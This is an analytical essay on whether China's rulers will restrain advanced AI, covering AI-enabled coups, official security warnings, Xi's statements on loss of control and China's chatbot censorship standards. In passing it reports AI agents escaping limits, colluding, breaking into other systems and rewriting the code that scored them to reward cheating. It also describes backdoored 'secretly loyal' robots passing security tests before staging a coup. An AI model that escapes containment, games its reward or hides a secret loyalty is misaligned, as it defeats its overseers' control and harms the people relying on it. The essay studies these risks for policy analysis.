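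The adviser must also have an aim of its own, or someone must have shaped its advice. A weaker version of the problem can arise without either condition. If a ruler always chooses from a list that an AI has drafted, the AI's mistakes and biases determine policy even if it is trying to help.

A ruler could consult several AI systems and compare their answers, as dictators have often used rival security services to watch one another. This might work for a while, but it would fail if the systems colluded. In the interview that 观察者网 translated, Hinton describes AI agents that had escaped their limits, learned to communicate with each other and colluded. They tried to break into another company's systems and change the code that scored them, so that they would be rewarded for cheating.

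Harari advises rulers like Putin, "Don't rush to embrace AI." A dictator could follow this advice by keeping AI out of government decisions while still paying laboratories to build the most capable models they can. Fear of being controlled by AI is a reason to be careful about how the government uses it, but not necessarily to slow its development.

### A coup without soldiers

A coup normally requires many people. Officers have to bring their units with them, soldiers have to follow orders, and officials have to turn up for work the next morning. Any of them can refuse, and each watches what the others do, much like the protesters in Kuran's model. Plotters have to recruit some of these people in advance, and any recruit could betray them.

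Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that advanced AI could make these people unnecessary, so that a very small group, or even one person, could seize power. They describe three ways this could happen:

- A head of government or military commander replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal only to that leader.
- The head of an AI project gives its systems a secret loyalty. Military robots, for example, might pass every security test and carry out a coup once the army has deployed them.
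- A few people get exclusive access to AI that is better than any human at designing weapons, planning, persuasion and hacking. They use it to gain power until nobody can stop them.

Davidson and colleagues think this could happen even in an established democracy. In China, the plotter might be a general, a security minister, the head of an AI company or the Party's own leader. Even a very powerful leader now needs the cooperation of the Politburo, the army and millions of officials. A leader with a loyal AI army and an AI civil service could ignore them all. The same person would still be in charge, but the Party as an institution would have lost power. The leader's interests can therefore differ from the Party's, although people who make the hopeful argument about China usually treat them as the same.

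A coup of this kind could also lead to a loss of control over the AI. One commenter in the online discussion of *AI-enabled coups* points out that the plotters would have to trust their AI systems to seize power, and couldn't easily use other people to keep those systems in check at the same time. If the AI had goals of its own, it would then have a very good opportunity to act on them.

Sensible precautions against a coup don't require anyone to slow AI development. Davidson and colleagues recommend testing AI systems for secret loyalties, giving several institutions access to the most capable ones, and buying the systems that run critical services from more than one supplier. An autocrat would probably like the tests but not the shared access, which would extend to potential rivals. A ruler would more naturally take control of the best laboratories and have them build faster.

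### The argument from love of power

The claim that China's rulers will resist uncontrolled AI therefore rests mainly on the danger of an AI that escapes. It can be written as four premises and a conclusion:

1. Rulers want to keep their power more than they want anything AI could give them.
2. An AI far more capable than people, if nobody could control it, would take that power away.
3. Nobody knows how to control such an AI, and it will probably be possible to build one before anybody does.
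4. Rulers believe premises 2 and 3.

Therefore, rulers will not build such an AI, and will stop companies in their countries from building it.

Tegmark gives the fullest version of this argument in *The Hopium Wars*, an October 2024 essay replying to Dario Amodei. Amodei had proposed that a coalition of democracies get ahead in AI and then offer its rivals a share of the benefits if they gave up competing. Tegmark objects that this treats AI as an arms race, in which the winner ends up better off than the loser. He calls it a suicide race because both sides lose if either builds an AI that nobody can control.

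Tegmark wants each government to allow "tool AI", meaning controllable systems that do specific jobs, and to hold back AGI until its developers can show that it is safe. Developers would have to quantify the risk, as jet engine makers do when they show that the chance of failure is below 0.0001 percent per hour. Governments already set safety standards for drugs and aircraft to protect their own citizens, and Tegmark expects them to do the same for AI without needing a treaty first. In a reply to a reader, he wrote that the Chinese Communist Party has no interest in disempowering itself by letting a Chinese company build AGI it can't control. Once the United States and China had set their own standards, they would cooperate to stop anyone else from building such AGI.

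Elon Musk described an earlier version of this warning on 12 July 2023, in a live audio conversation on Twitter with two members of Congress, Ro Khanna and Mike Gallagher. Butts's *Elon Musk says China is ‘on team humanity’* reports that Musk said he had given the warning to senior Chinese leaders during a visit at the end of May. He thought it had resonated, because "no government wants to find itself unseated by a digital superintelligence".

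Musk did meet senior officials, including the ministers for commerce and technology and the Party secretary of Shanghai, according to MIT Technology Review's *Elon Musk’s quiet, untweeted China trip* (2023). Reuters reported that he also met Ding Xuexiang, the Party's sixth-ranking official, though neither Musk nor the government announced that meeting. But Musk's account is evidence only of what he thought the officials felt.

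The dates also cast doubt on Tegmark's account to CNBC, in which China issued regulations less than a month after the warning. If both men mean the same visit, China issued its rules on generative AI six weeks after Musk left, the day after the Twitter conversation. The regulator had published a draft in April, before Musk arrived, so the warning can't have prompted the draft.

Musk had a reason to present Beijing as cooperative, too. In the same conversation he admitted to having "some vested interests in China", including Tesla's factory in Shanghai. Gallagher replied that the Party was more likely to use AI to suppress free speech and religion, TechSpot reported. Both men could be right, because a government that uses AI for repression can still fear losing control of it.

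Hinton has made the point most simply, saying that the Party does not want to lose power to AI. AiNews.com's *Geoffrey Hinton* reports a talk at a seminar of the Royal Swedish Academy of Engineering Sciences in which he argued that this shared threat could unite nations. Chang and Hsiao's *AI guru warns superintelligence could endanger humanity; praises China's AI governance* reports that he later told the Financial Times, in September 2025, that many Chinese officials understand the existential risk better than Western politicians do, and mentioned his own discussions in Shanghai. His account is first-hand, but officials who invite him to talk about the dangers of AI are probably more worried about them than their colleagues are.

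Hinton doesn't draw Tegmark's conclusion, however. He told One Decision that he saw no chance of stopping AI development, because AI has too many good uses and no country will let others inspect all its servers. He expects countries to keep developing AI but work together to prevent a takeover, as the Soviet Union and the United States did to prevent nuclear war.

Hinton thinks people will fail to keep control of AI much smarter than they are, so his preferred solution is for researchers to make it care about people as a mother cares about her baby. People would then be safe and well looked after, but they wouldn't be in charge. If the Party does not want to lose power to AI, it should dislike this good outcome nearly as much as the bad one.

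### The appeal of an obedient machine

The argument from love of power applies to elected governments as well as dictators. The American government doesn't want an AI to overthrow it either, yet it hasn't stopped American companies from trying to build superintelligence. Tegmark's explanation is that leaders in both countries haven't understood the danger, because well-funded campaigns have told them that scientists will learn to control AGI in time. So he thinks the fourth premise is still false. Another possible explanation is that a ruler who understood the danger might still decide to take the risk.

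Love of power gives a ruler a reason to want AI that obeys. The Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu had about 40,000 secret police agents and 400,000 civilian informers, according to figures Harari gives in the Spotmedia interview, but even they couldn't watch everyone all the time. In December 1989 the army changed sides, and Ceaușescu was dead within days. AI surveillance would have let him watch everyone, and an army of machines that followed every order would not have changed sides.

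*Nexus, by Yuval Noah Harari*, a page on Pedro Doria's wiki, describes a "dictator's dilemma" in which a dictator can either hand decisive power to AI or keep depending on human subordinates who can't be trusted. Both options are dangerous, so fear of losing power doesn't settle which one to choose.

A little arithmetic shows what does. Suppose a ruler cares only about staying in power. Let *q* be the ruler's chance of staying in power without advanced AI, *r* the chance with an AI that obeys, and *p* the chance that the AI will in fact obey. If a disobedient AI is certain to remove the ruler, then building it is the better bet when

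p × r > q

A secure ruler might have an 80 percent chance of staying in power without the AI and a 95 percent chance with an obedient one. This ruler should build it only if *p* is above 0.80 ÷ 0.95, or about 84 percent, which means the risk of losing control must be below about 16 percent. For a ruler with only a 50 percent chance without the AI, the threshold falls to 0.50 ÷ 0.95, or about 53 percent, so this ruler should accept a risk of up to about 47 percent.

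These numbers are invented, and real rulers care about other things, including their own lives and their children's. But the example shows that wanting power doesn't by itself make a ruler cautious about AI. Both rulers want power equally, and the one with more to fear from other people has reason to accept more risk from AI. Fear of losing power makes a ruler cautious about AI only if the danger from AI looks large compared with the danger from generals, rivals and popular uprisings.

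### Believing that one's own engineers could fail

Much then depends on *p*, which a ruler must rely on other people to estimate. The engineers who know the AI best depend on the project for their careers. In a government where officials hesitate to report bad news about housing, few will want to tell the leader that the country's most prestigious AI laboratory may be unable to control what it is building.

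The people who have thought most about the danger aren't necessarily deterred by it. In *The Hopium Wars*, Tegmark notes that Amodei and others who want democracies to race ahead agree that smarter-than-human AI could take over, but predict that they won't lose control of it. Chinese leaders could likewise accept everything Musk told them and still trust their own engineers to keep AI under control.

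Their experience with earlier technology may encourage them. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, a consultancy, told CNBC that people shouldn't count on China limiting its AI capabilities out of fear for Party rule, because similar predictions about the internet all proved false. Schaefer expects China to try to dominate AGI while building a system of rules and technical controls to limit what AGI may do within China.

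The comparison with the internet is good evidence about what the leaders are likely to believe, but weaker evidence that they would be right. The internet carried messages between people, and the Party could control it by controlling the companies and the users. AGI might have plans of its own and try to persuade officials not to restrict it. Rules about what AGI is allowed to do at home will protect the Party only if the AGI follows them.

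Chan reports that Chinese policymakers seem to regard runaway AI progress as a long way off, so the country's leaders may not think they have to settle this yet. An accident could change that, especially if a Chinese laboratory failed to contain its own model. The leaders would find that much harder to explain away than a model's escape from an American company, which they could easily blame on American engineers.

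## What Chinese leaders say they fear

Concern for the Party's rule can restrain China's leaders on AI only if they think AI threatens it. The fullest public account of their worries is an article by Chen Yixin, the state security minister, in *China Cyberspace*, the internet regulator's magazine. It appeared on 13 September 2026, eleven days before Trump and Xi were due to meet in Washington.

Journalists disagreed about what Chen had warned of. According to the Los Angeles Times' *AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi's visit to Washington*, he warned that "runaway AI capabilities could threaten Communist Party control". Bloomberg's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026) describes him as worried about adversaries abusing AI. A minister who fears runaway AI has a reason to want less capable models, while one who fears adversaries with AI might want better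 models than theirs. We can mostly settle the question by checking Chen's text for whether a foreign adversary, a domestic opponent, or the AI system would do the harm in each danger he describes.

### Chen's six dangers

The list is available in Chinese in JRJ's *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026), whose title means "China's state security minister: AI development brings six major risks and challenges". In summary, Chen writes that:

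1. Hostile forces and people with ulterior motives use deepfakes, AI-written posts and automated accounts to mass-produce political rumours and turn people against each other. This directly threatens China's political, institutional and ideological security.
2. AI makes it much cheaper to find flaws in software and attack through them. Chen names two American models, Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs of a new stage in which AI fights AI, and sees a serious risk to China's critical infrastructure.
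3. Foreign intelligence agencies use AI to collect state data, trade secrets and personal information. Some Chinese users help them by putting sensitive material into foreign AI products. Others install open-source AI agents, such as the "lobster" tools that became popular in early 2026, which outsiders can use to take over a device.
4. Certain countries use their lead in AI, in the name of national security, to stop others from catching up. Their methods include trade blacklists, technology controls, industry standards and closed models.
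5. AI unsettles the way officials govern society. Opaque algorithms and poisoned data may worsen existing prejudices, and when an automated system makes a decision it is hard to say who is responsible. The law keeps falling behind.
6. AI is changing war, because the side with the better algorithms sees more, judges better and strikes more accurately. Chen's example is the American and Israeli conflict with Iran, in which AI went from a supporting role to a key one.

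Five of the six dangers on Chen's list come from adversaries. Cyberattacks, espionage, technology controls and military AI come from foreign ones, though careless Chinese users make spying easier. Political rumours can come from abroad or from opponents at home, since "hostile forces" covers both. The sixth danger, to social governance, has no obvious enemy behind it except whoever poisons the data. It is the closest the list gets to a danger from AI itself, but bias and unclear responsibility are problems with systems that do roughly what their operators set them to do. The list does not include AI that resists its operators.

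Bloomberg's reading fits the list much better than the Los Angeles Times's "runaway AI" does. The Los Angeles Times may have meant only that capabilities are growing quickly, which Chen does believe, but many readers will have pictured a machine that nobody can stop. Lily Kuo of the New York Times, whose report Infobae published in Spanish, noticed that Chen warned about the Party's hold on power, while American warnings have mostly been about AI escaping human control or threatening humanity. The French magazine Le Grand Continent, in *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA* (2026), also concludes that the Party worries most about its control of the political process.

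Some of the dangers already had recent examples, which would alarm an intelligence chief with or without a theory of superintelligence. In the week before the article appeared, according to Kuo, a small team of researchers in California revealed a hacking tool that could have taken over millions of WeChat accounts. Anthropic had also just said that Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, was forwarding its users' questions to Claude. The questions included video surveillance linked to the Chinese military and confidential information from well-known Chinese technology companies.

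Unemployment isn't one of the six dangers, though many outsiders would rank it among the main ways AI could cause unrest in China. Chen may regard it as another ministry's responsibility.

Chen and the ministry had been saying similar things for years. In November 2023 the ministry published an article on AI and national security that listed data theft, cyberattacks, and risks to the economy and the military, according to a summary by the US law firm Akin Gump, *National Security Challenges Raised by Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Liu's *From AI to data leaks, cyber dangers threaten China's infrastructure* describes an earlier article by Chen in the same regulator's journal, which already mentioned AI-driven "cognitive warfare" and called online rumours the most prevalent hazard. MLex's *China intelligence chief flags AI warfare as key front in tech rivalry* (2026) reports that in April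 2026 Chen wrote about military AI in *Qiushi*, the Party's main theory journal. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology at the Brookings Institution, told Kuo that the September warning was much broader than earlier ones about a particular model or software flaw. Even so, it extends the same worry about enemies.

### What Chen wants done

Chen's proposals also show what kind of danger he has in mind. The first, in the order given by Taiwan's United Daily News, is to uphold the Party's overall leadership, including its control of the internet and data. He then calls for closer coordination between government departments and better early warning of risks, with a new platform for supervising AI security. He also wants more innovation, stronger laws, new ways of mobilising the public, and international cooperation.

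He uses "innovation" to mean faster work on the technology itself. Singapore's Lianhe Zaobao reports that he wants Chinese researchers to work on areas including computing chips, development software, the basic principles of AI, shared pools of data and a national network of computing centres. These newspapers describe no proposal to slow development of the most capable models. Speeding up makes sense if the danger is an enemy with better AI, because China can use its own AI to find and repair its weak points before foreign hackers find them. It would be a strange response to the danger that Chinese engineers might lose control of what they build.

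One proposal could well lead researchers to report on loss of control. Chen calls for more research into where AI is heading and into the potential risks of emerging technologies, but he doesn't present loss of control as the reason for it.

The cooperation Chen has in mind is also quite different from a mutual slowdown. In the translation in China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026), he says that China will "firmly oppose hegemonism and technological barriers" and work for fair, open international rules and the sharing of achievements. In practice, he is asking the United States to remove its export controls, which would speed up Chinese AI.

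The article came out the day after Amodei's public call for a slower pace, but it may not have been a reply. Bloomberg saw no sign of coordination and noted that Chen didn't mention the American calls to slow down. According to an AI-generated summary on the Hong Kong site etnet, the article was also in the magazine's eighth issue of 2026. If so, Chen had probably finished it before Amodei's post appeared.

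### Xi Jinping and "loss of control"

Xi has come closer than Chen to the fear that the hopeful argument depends on, though it took him several years. In 2018 he spoke of AI mainly as an opportunity. That October he told the Politburo that AI was a strategic technology and a way for China to win the initiative in global competition, according to Xinhua journalists Wang and Zhang (2026) in *学习手记丨习近平总书记指引人工智能发展与治理* ("Study notes: General Secretary Xi Jinping guides the development and governance of AI"). A month earlier, in a letter to the World AI Conference in Shanghai, he had mentioned problems, but they were new questions of law, security, employment, ethics and government.

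The Politburo held another study session on AI in April 2025. Xinhua's *Xi urges promoting healthy, orderly development of AI* (2025) reports that Xi wanted AI to develop in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". He also told officials to mobilise the whole country's resources, rely on China's own technology and concentrate on applications. Chen's article, translated by Cowhig in *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (2026), opens with a line from around that time in which Xi urges officials to "firmly retain the initiative in the development and governance of artificial intelligence". These are mostly instructions for a country that intends to build a lot of AI, with safety as a condition on how it does so.

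Xi began warning about loss of control in 2026. In January, at a Politburo session on future technologies, he warned that technology could slip out of control. On 17 July he applied the warning to AI specifically, in a public speech at the World AI Conference. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German think tank, writes in DigiChina's *Forum* that this was his first known mention of the risk in connection with AI.

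Xi opened the speech with four questions, which the state news agency reproduced in *习言道｜人工智能向何处去* ("Xi's words: where is AI going?"; Yuan, 2026). The first two were how people should get along with machines that begin to think, and how to guarantee safety when algorithms take part in decisions. Xi then called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to deal with AI's "inherent and derived risks", so that AI always stays under human control. The faster the technology develops, he said, the more promptly governments must improve their measures against loss of control. He also objected to countries that stretch the idea of national security or put their own security above that of others, a complaint about American export controls.

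Specialists disagreed about what he meant. Arcesati thinks "loss of control" probably does mean AI systems misbehaving. The distinction between inherent and derived risks supports this reading, because inherent risks would come from flaws in a model's design and derived risks from its effects or use. But Arcesati doesn't think the speech shows that the leaders worry about alignment, the problem of making a system's aims match those of the people responsible for it.

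Arcesati's doubt comes partly from an essay that the Party's top theory journal published the day before the speech. The essay seems to define human control more broadly, as preserving human judgment and power in an age of AI. By this definition, officials who approved whatever an algorithm recommended would have lost control even if the algorithm worked perfectly. A leader who feared this could simply tell officials to use their own judgment.

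Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group, a consultancy, is more impressed by how prominent the risks were in the speech. Chinese leaders used to mention safety near the end of their remarks on AI, or in a single perfunctory phrase. Lu thinks this changed because Chinese models are now near the frontier, and a country that wants to lead on AI has to address other countries' concerns about it. Lu leaves open whether the shift is "strategic or opportunistic". Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina, thinks much of Beijing's message at the conference was meant for developing countries, which have no frontier laboratories and might welcome Chinese models.

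Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China expects the speech to lead to stricter rules, but also notes Xi's continued support for open-source AI. That support seems hard to reconcile with a strong fear of losing control. If Xi thought that Chinese models might soon act against the people running them, one of his first steps would be to stop developers from publishing the weights. He may think that today's models are safe enough to publish but that later ones won't be. Arcesati mentions press reports that China may restrict some access to its open models, but it isn't clear whether officials are worried about alignment or about foreigners acquiring Chinese know-how.

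The Chinese word for loss of control, *shikong*, is too broad to reveal much about what Chinese leaders fear. *人工智能风险相关术语研究（二）* (2025), a glossary of AI risk terms from CISS, a research centre at Tsinghua University, reports that Chinese writing had no definition of the word as applied to AI. In ordinary use, it can mean that a thing stops working according to the rules or to people's wishes, or that people lose the ability to manage it. The first meaning covers both a self-driving car that veers off the road and a superintelligence that takes over a government.

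Officials also use the word 失控 ("loss of control") against the United States. In March 2026 a Chinese journalist asked Jiang Bin, a defence ministry spokesman, about American demands that technology companies give the military unrestricted use of their AI. Jiang replied that letting algorithms decide who lives and dies erodes the ethical limits on war, according to Tencent News' *人工智能军事应用应坚持由人主导、防止失控* ("Military uses of AI should keep humans in charge and prevent loss of control"). The English version of the headline uses the phrase "technological runaway". The worry may be sincere, but it is also a useful criticism of a rival's military.

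### What the experts tell them

Chinese experts discuss loss of control much more directly than the top leaders do. In September 2025 China's most influential AI standards body published the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, call it a comprehensive account of how the country's technical experts and policy advisers understand AI's risks and how to deal with them. They see growing concern since the first version, published a year earlier, about the abuse of open-source models and loss of control over AI.

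The framework covers loss of control as well as misuse, so it is better evidence than Chen's list that people in the Chinese system take loss of control seriously as a separate danger. But advisers and standards experts wrote it, and the Politburo may not share their view.

Some experts go further in a report for the World Internet Conference, a forum that the Cyberspace Administration of China organises. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led the work, and about 40 other experts contributed. Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy that took part, says in *AI Safety in China #24* that the report warns of risks to strategic stability and "even human survival", and of loss of control as AI approaches superintelligence. The Cyberspace Administration, which also published Chen's article about hostile forces, evidently doesn't regard superintelligence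 as a forbidden subject, but hosting the report doesn't mean it agrees with it.

In *从二阶防控到四阶规避* ("From second-order control to fourth-order avoidance"), Weng (2025) asks how to prevent an "AI Chernobyl". Weng, a doctoral researcher at the Central Party School, which trains the Party's senior officials, proposes engineering-style safeguards such as safety thresholds, worst-case planning, and fault-tolerant backup systems.

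The comparison to Chernobyl shows how AI could hurt the Party without taking over. The reactor had no goals, but its operators didn't fully understand it and lost control of it. The accident and the secrecy around it damaged the Soviet government's reputation. A leader who had never heard of superintelligence could worry about a similar accident with AI, and so might accept testing and emergency planning while still wanting Chinese AI to become more capable.

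China's national emergency plan, which covers disasters such as epidemics and earthquakes, now also lists AI *anquan* (safety or security). That could mean a rogue system, a cyberattack or a flood of fake videos. Emergency planners have to prepare for unlikely events as well as likely ones, so the entry shows that officials consider an AI emergency possible but gives little indication of which kind they expect.

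### Do the leaders expect AGI?

If China's leaders think AGI is a fantasy, or a problem for their successors, the danger that it might overthrow the Party won't affect what they do now.

Suppose an American researcher and a Chinese official agree that, if anyone builds AGI, there is a 30 percent chance that people lose control of it. The researcher thinks there is an 80 percent chance of AGI within ten years, and the official thinks there is a 10 percent chance. The researcher would then put the chance of losing control of AGI in that time at 24 percent (0.8 × 0.3), and the official would put it at 3 percent (0.1 × 0.3). These numbers are invented, but they show how two people could agree on how dangerous AGI would be and still disagree about whether to slow down.

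Much of the evidence suggests that the leaders' views are closer to the official's. Lu writes that when Chinese models were behind, decision-makers treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant, low priority and thought that regulating applications was enough. Xi repeatedly stresses applications in his instructions. The main national programme, "AI Plus", is a plan to put AI into factories, hospitals and offices, and the new Five-Year Plan, adopted in March 2026, calls for its full implementation. Cowhig lists the six areas of AI Plus as science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. If the government expected a machine to match people at nearly all mental work within a few years, it would probably say more about what happens next.

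The same Five-Year Plan includes a line on AGI, but the Chinese phrase, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can also mean general-purpose AI, such as a chatbot that handles many kinds of task. A planner could use the phrase without expecting a machine as capable as a person, so one line in a long plan is weak evidence that the planners expect one.

There is better evidence on the other side. China's leaders have had access to at least one scientist, Wen Gao, who takes the possibility seriously. In July 2026 Xi asked how people should live with machines that begin to think. Arcesati connects this question to a long-standing Chinese vision of people and machines working together, which seems right given how much of the conference was about robots and AI agents. Even so, the question suggests that Xi sees AI as more than better factory equipment.

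The actions of Chinese organisations may be more revealing than official statements. US officials have found evidence that entities linked to China are trying to steal or copy the most advanced American models, according to the Los Angeles Times. The newspaper takes this as a sign that China ultimately wants similar capabilities, despite its public emphasis on using AI throughout the economy. That inference is reasonable, but a company with no view about AGI might still copy a frontier model just because it writes better code.

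Chinese leaders probably don't all have the same view, and some may not have one. But even a leader who doubts AGI has had reason to worry about control since the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face. Kyle Chan told the Los Angeles Times that China is watching incidents like this "very closely" and is growing more concerned about loss of control. The agents weren't AGI, so a leader could conclude from the incident that AI agents need better containment without concluding that they will ever be able to govern China.

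There is strong evidence that China's leaders believe people could use AI to threaten the Party. But the evidence that they expect AI itself to take power from the Party is weak, consisting largely of a few phrases in Xi's speeches and warnings from experts whose influence is hard to measure.

### Public words and private beliefs

These texts are all public, and Chinese officials choose their public words carefully. They might be less frightened than the texts suggest, or more frightened, because a ruling party doesn't gain much by announcing that it could lose control.

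These statements were made to different audiences. Chen wrote for Chinese officials in a regulator's magazine, using the usual language of Party documents and giving a long section to Xi's thinking before discussing the dangers. Xi was speaking to foreign guests he wanted to join a new AI organisation in Shanghai. In January 2025 Ding Xuexiang, one of the seven most senior leaders, warned against unrestrained competition in AI at the World Economic Forum in Davos (Concordia AI, *AI Safety in China #19*, 2025). Such a warning is easy to give when the foreign audience wants to hear it, and it favours a country that is behind. Chen's article is a better guide to policy because the officials who read it may have to act on it, though Xi's speech may be a better guide to what worries Xi.

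Chen also has a bureaucratic interest, because his proposals for more monitoring and closer coordination would give his ministry more to do. But political security was a concern well before his article. Zeng (2025), in *ChatGPT as a security threat*, finds that ChatGPT's success raised Chinese concerns about ideological and regime security as well as about falling behind, and that China responded by regulating generative AI to preserve stability at home. Because this fear also appears in policy, Chen is less likely to be raising it only to benefit his ministry.

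The day after Chen's article appeared, Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, complained about American "threat narratives". Chen's warning about AI and Guo's complaint are consistent if Beijing thinks the danger is America's use of AI. Henry Gao, a law professor at Singapore Management University, read Chen's article as a red line before the Washington talks. He told Kuo that Beijing sees AI safety in terms of rivalry and won't trade away political security for an international safety agreement.

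How worried Chinese leaders sound may also depend on how well their companies are doing. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, argue that Chinese policy has moved back and forth between control and growth since 2017, depending on how strong leaders think China's technology and economy are. Lu's explanation of the July speech, that Beijing talks more about safety now that its models have nearly caught up, fits this pattern. Kyle Chan, however, said in September that China seemed more willing to discuss an agreement because it was falling behind. Both could be right, since leaders may talk about safety when their position is strong and ask for limits when it is weak. What leaders say could therefore change with the next good or bad model, even if their beliefs stayed the same.

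The only evidence beyond public texts is a claim by an unnamed US official, who told the Los Angeles Times that Chen's blunt assessment accurately reflects private thinking inside Xi's government about the growing risks. The official may have had access to intelligence, but gave no details that outsiders could check. The Trump administration was divided over whether to negotiate with China, so an official who wanted talks would have had a reason to say that Beijing was privately worried.

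The official's confirmation, even if accurate, may not mean that Xi's government privately fears runaway AI, as readers of the newspaper's account would assume. Chen's six dangers are about hostile forces, foreign hackers, spies, technology controls, outdated laws and better-armed enemies. If these are also the private fears of China's leaders, then they are as worried as they sound, but mostly about what other people will do with AI.

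## What China's AI rules restrain and what they leave free

A government that is cautious about AI can control what AI systems say and who uses them, or it can limit how capable they become. Chen's fears are mainly reasons for control, but only limiting capability would slow China in its competition with the United States. China controls content in great detail, but it is much less clear whether it limits capability.

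### How a chatbot reaches the public

The basic rules are in the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which took effect in August 2023. Pan and Xu discuss two of the articles in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*. Article 4 requires generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and bans content that incites people to overturn the socialist system or that undermines social stability. Article 17 requires a company whose service could shape public opinion or mobilise people to complete a security assessment and register with the regulator before launch. Article 17's concern with mobilisation fits King and colleagues' finding that censors mainly removed posts about collective action.

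A national standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), adds numerical requirements to the rules. It is the final version of the draft on chatbot safety that CSET translated, and it took effect on 1 November 2025. Some of the companies that must follow the standard helped write it, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and MiniMax, as did a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

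The controls start with the training data. Before a company collects text from a website or dataset, it has to check a random sample. If more than 5 percent of the sample contains "illegal and unhealthy" information, the company can't use that source. For example, if 60 of 1,000 articles sampled from a foreign newspaper's archive break the rules, the company has to give up the whole archive, including the articles that don't. If a source passes, the company samples the data again after collecting it, then filters all of it with methods such as keyword searches, classifiers and manual spot checks.

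The finished model's answers have to pass a test. *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, by Bit Wise, describes the test in the 2024 draft. The company writes at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks, with extra questions on politics and discrimination, and updates them every month as the censors' instructions change. Under the final standard, at least 90 percent of the sampled answers must be free of all 31 risks.

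A second test covers questions that the model should refuse to answer. The draft required it to refuse more than 95 percent of them. According to a summary by the vendor Tech Jacks Solutions, the final version also limits how often the model may refuse harmless questions, so a company can't pass by building a chatbot that refuses nearly everything. In a test with 300 questions of each kind, the model must refuse at least 285 of the forbidden ones and no more than 15 of the permitted ones.

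Companies run these tests themselves, and the standard is officially only a recommendation. But to register, they must submit their test questions, blocked keywords and data-labelling rules, and the authorities then run their own tests. Bit Wise cites NetEase, a technology company that sells compliance services, as saying that provincial regulators often expect more than the standard requires. NetEase advises applicants to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 questions and show a refusal rate of at least 97 percent. By November 2025, 611 generative AI services and 306 apps had registered, according to the research institute CEIAS.

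The controls continue after launch. Companies must label all AI-generated text, images and video so that officials can trace it, according to a December 2025 Wall Street Journal article reproduced in Slashdot's *China Is Worried AI Threatens Party Rule*. The authorities said they had removed 960,000 pieces of illegal or harmful AI content during three months of an enforcement campaign, but the total doesn't show how much of it was political.

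Enforcement also extends to the models themselves. According to the regulator's report on a campaign from April to July 2025, quoted by Pan and Xu, the company BaiChuan stopped using questionable data sources, and other companies improved their software for blocking politically sensitive and pornographic content. Similar campaigns now cover websites that host open-source models. A host can face penalties if it doesn't promptly remove a problematic model or dataset, according to China Policy.

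### Dangers that the tests leave out

A model could satisfy all of these rules and still be extremely capable. For instance, it might be able to write working attack software and pass the tests because it gave approved answers about Taiwan and refused to discuss Tiananmen Square.

The drafters at one point considered more extreme dangers. The standard grew out of a February 2024 technical document, translated by CSET, in which they told developers to pay attention to whether AI could deceive people, copy or modify itself, write malware, or help make biological or chemical weapons. The document didn't explain how to check for any of this. Bit Wise notes that the drafters dropped the passage from the draft national standard, published three months later.

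The standard also applies only to AI services for the public. A laboratory that trains a powerful model and keeps it for its own researchers does not have to register it, even though the model could escape before any customer used it.

Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), written after the July conference in Shanghai, describes the same priorities. Chinese authorities were still focused on information security and content rather than catastrophic misuse or loss of control. The laboratories generally treated safety as a legal obligation, not a research priority of their own.

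Some newer rules could reach further into research. In April 2026 the industry ministry and nine other departments introduced expert ethics reviews for high-risk AI work, according to CnTechPost's *China tightens AI oversight with new ethics review and service rules* (2026). The lawyer Zhao (2026) describes three further sets of rules from July, on AI ethics, AI agents and chatbots that imitate people. An ethics committee could in principle object to training a dangerous model, but it would have to oppose a company that wanted to finish the model and probably officials who wanted it too.

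### What censorship costs

Pan and Xu's study is the most direct measurement of how these controls affect answers. They asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics, repeating each question 100 times in separate conversations. The questions covered events censored on social media, events in Human Rights Watch reports, and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked.

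When Pan and Xu asked their questions in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60 percent of them, DeepSeek about 36 percent, Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent. No American model refused more than 2.8 percent. The Chinese models also gave shorter answers, even with refusals excluded.

About 22 percent of DeepSeek's responses were completely inaccurate, compared with 6 to 10 percent for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, who won the Nobel Peace Prize while in a Chinese prison, as a Japanese scientist known for nuclear weapons technology. BaiChuan's rate was about 8 percent, within the American range, though a model that refuses most questions has fewer chances to answer incorrectly.

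These differences might have causes other than regulation. Pan and Xu looked for signs that the Chinese models were weaker or had learned from text that was already censored. The models refused less often in English, which suggests that the training text matters, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models. The gap between the two groups shrank on 30 less sensitive topics, which shouldn't have happened if the Chinese models were just worse at answering questions. ChatGLM refused least of the Chinese models and was the only one of them released before the 2023 rules took effect. This suggests that the rules had an effect, but one early model is weak evidence, and Pan and Xu caution that their study can't show that regulation caused the refusals.

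Some evidence now supports Yang and Roberts's warning that Chinese censorship can bias foreign models too. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* reports evidence of this bias in every model studied. Fortune (2026) describes research suggesting that text from China's controlled media affects American models through their training data, though the research doesn't show that Beijing deliberately manipulated the models.

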